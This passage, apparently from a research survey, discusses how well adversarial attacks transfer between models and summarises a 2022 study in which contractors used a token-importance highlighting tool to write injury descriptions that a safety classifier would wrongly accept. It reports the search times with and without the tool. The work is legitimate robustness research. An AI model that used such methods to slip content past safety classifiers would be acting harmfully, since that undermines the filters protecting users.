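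The classification is too strict for FIA, which might also reduce the model difference. FIA's weights come from masked copies of the image, and Zheng and colleagues elsewhere treat random transformations as a way to imitate other models. An upper limit also cannot show that an attack that ignores one of its terms must transfer badly. The choice of surrogates still matters to the argument for maps, because a varied set would add little if all models used the same features.

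### Token scores and human search

Importance scores can also guide people. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations that described an injury. They then paid contractors to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier would accept. A tool highlighted the tokens (words or parts of words) that mattered most to the classifier's score.

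Against the original classifier, contractors took about 20 minutes to find a successful passage without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After training on adversarial examples made the classifier more robust, the times rose to 44 and 26 minutes. The tool cut the search time by 35% and 41%, respectively. Even with the tool, contractors still had to make sure that each passage described an injury.

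Besides showing token scores, the tool suggested words to substitute or insert and used the classifier's output to help choose among them, which is a form of direct querying. Measuring how much of the time saved came from the importance scores would require a version that offered suggestions with no highlighting, or with randomly highlighted tokens.
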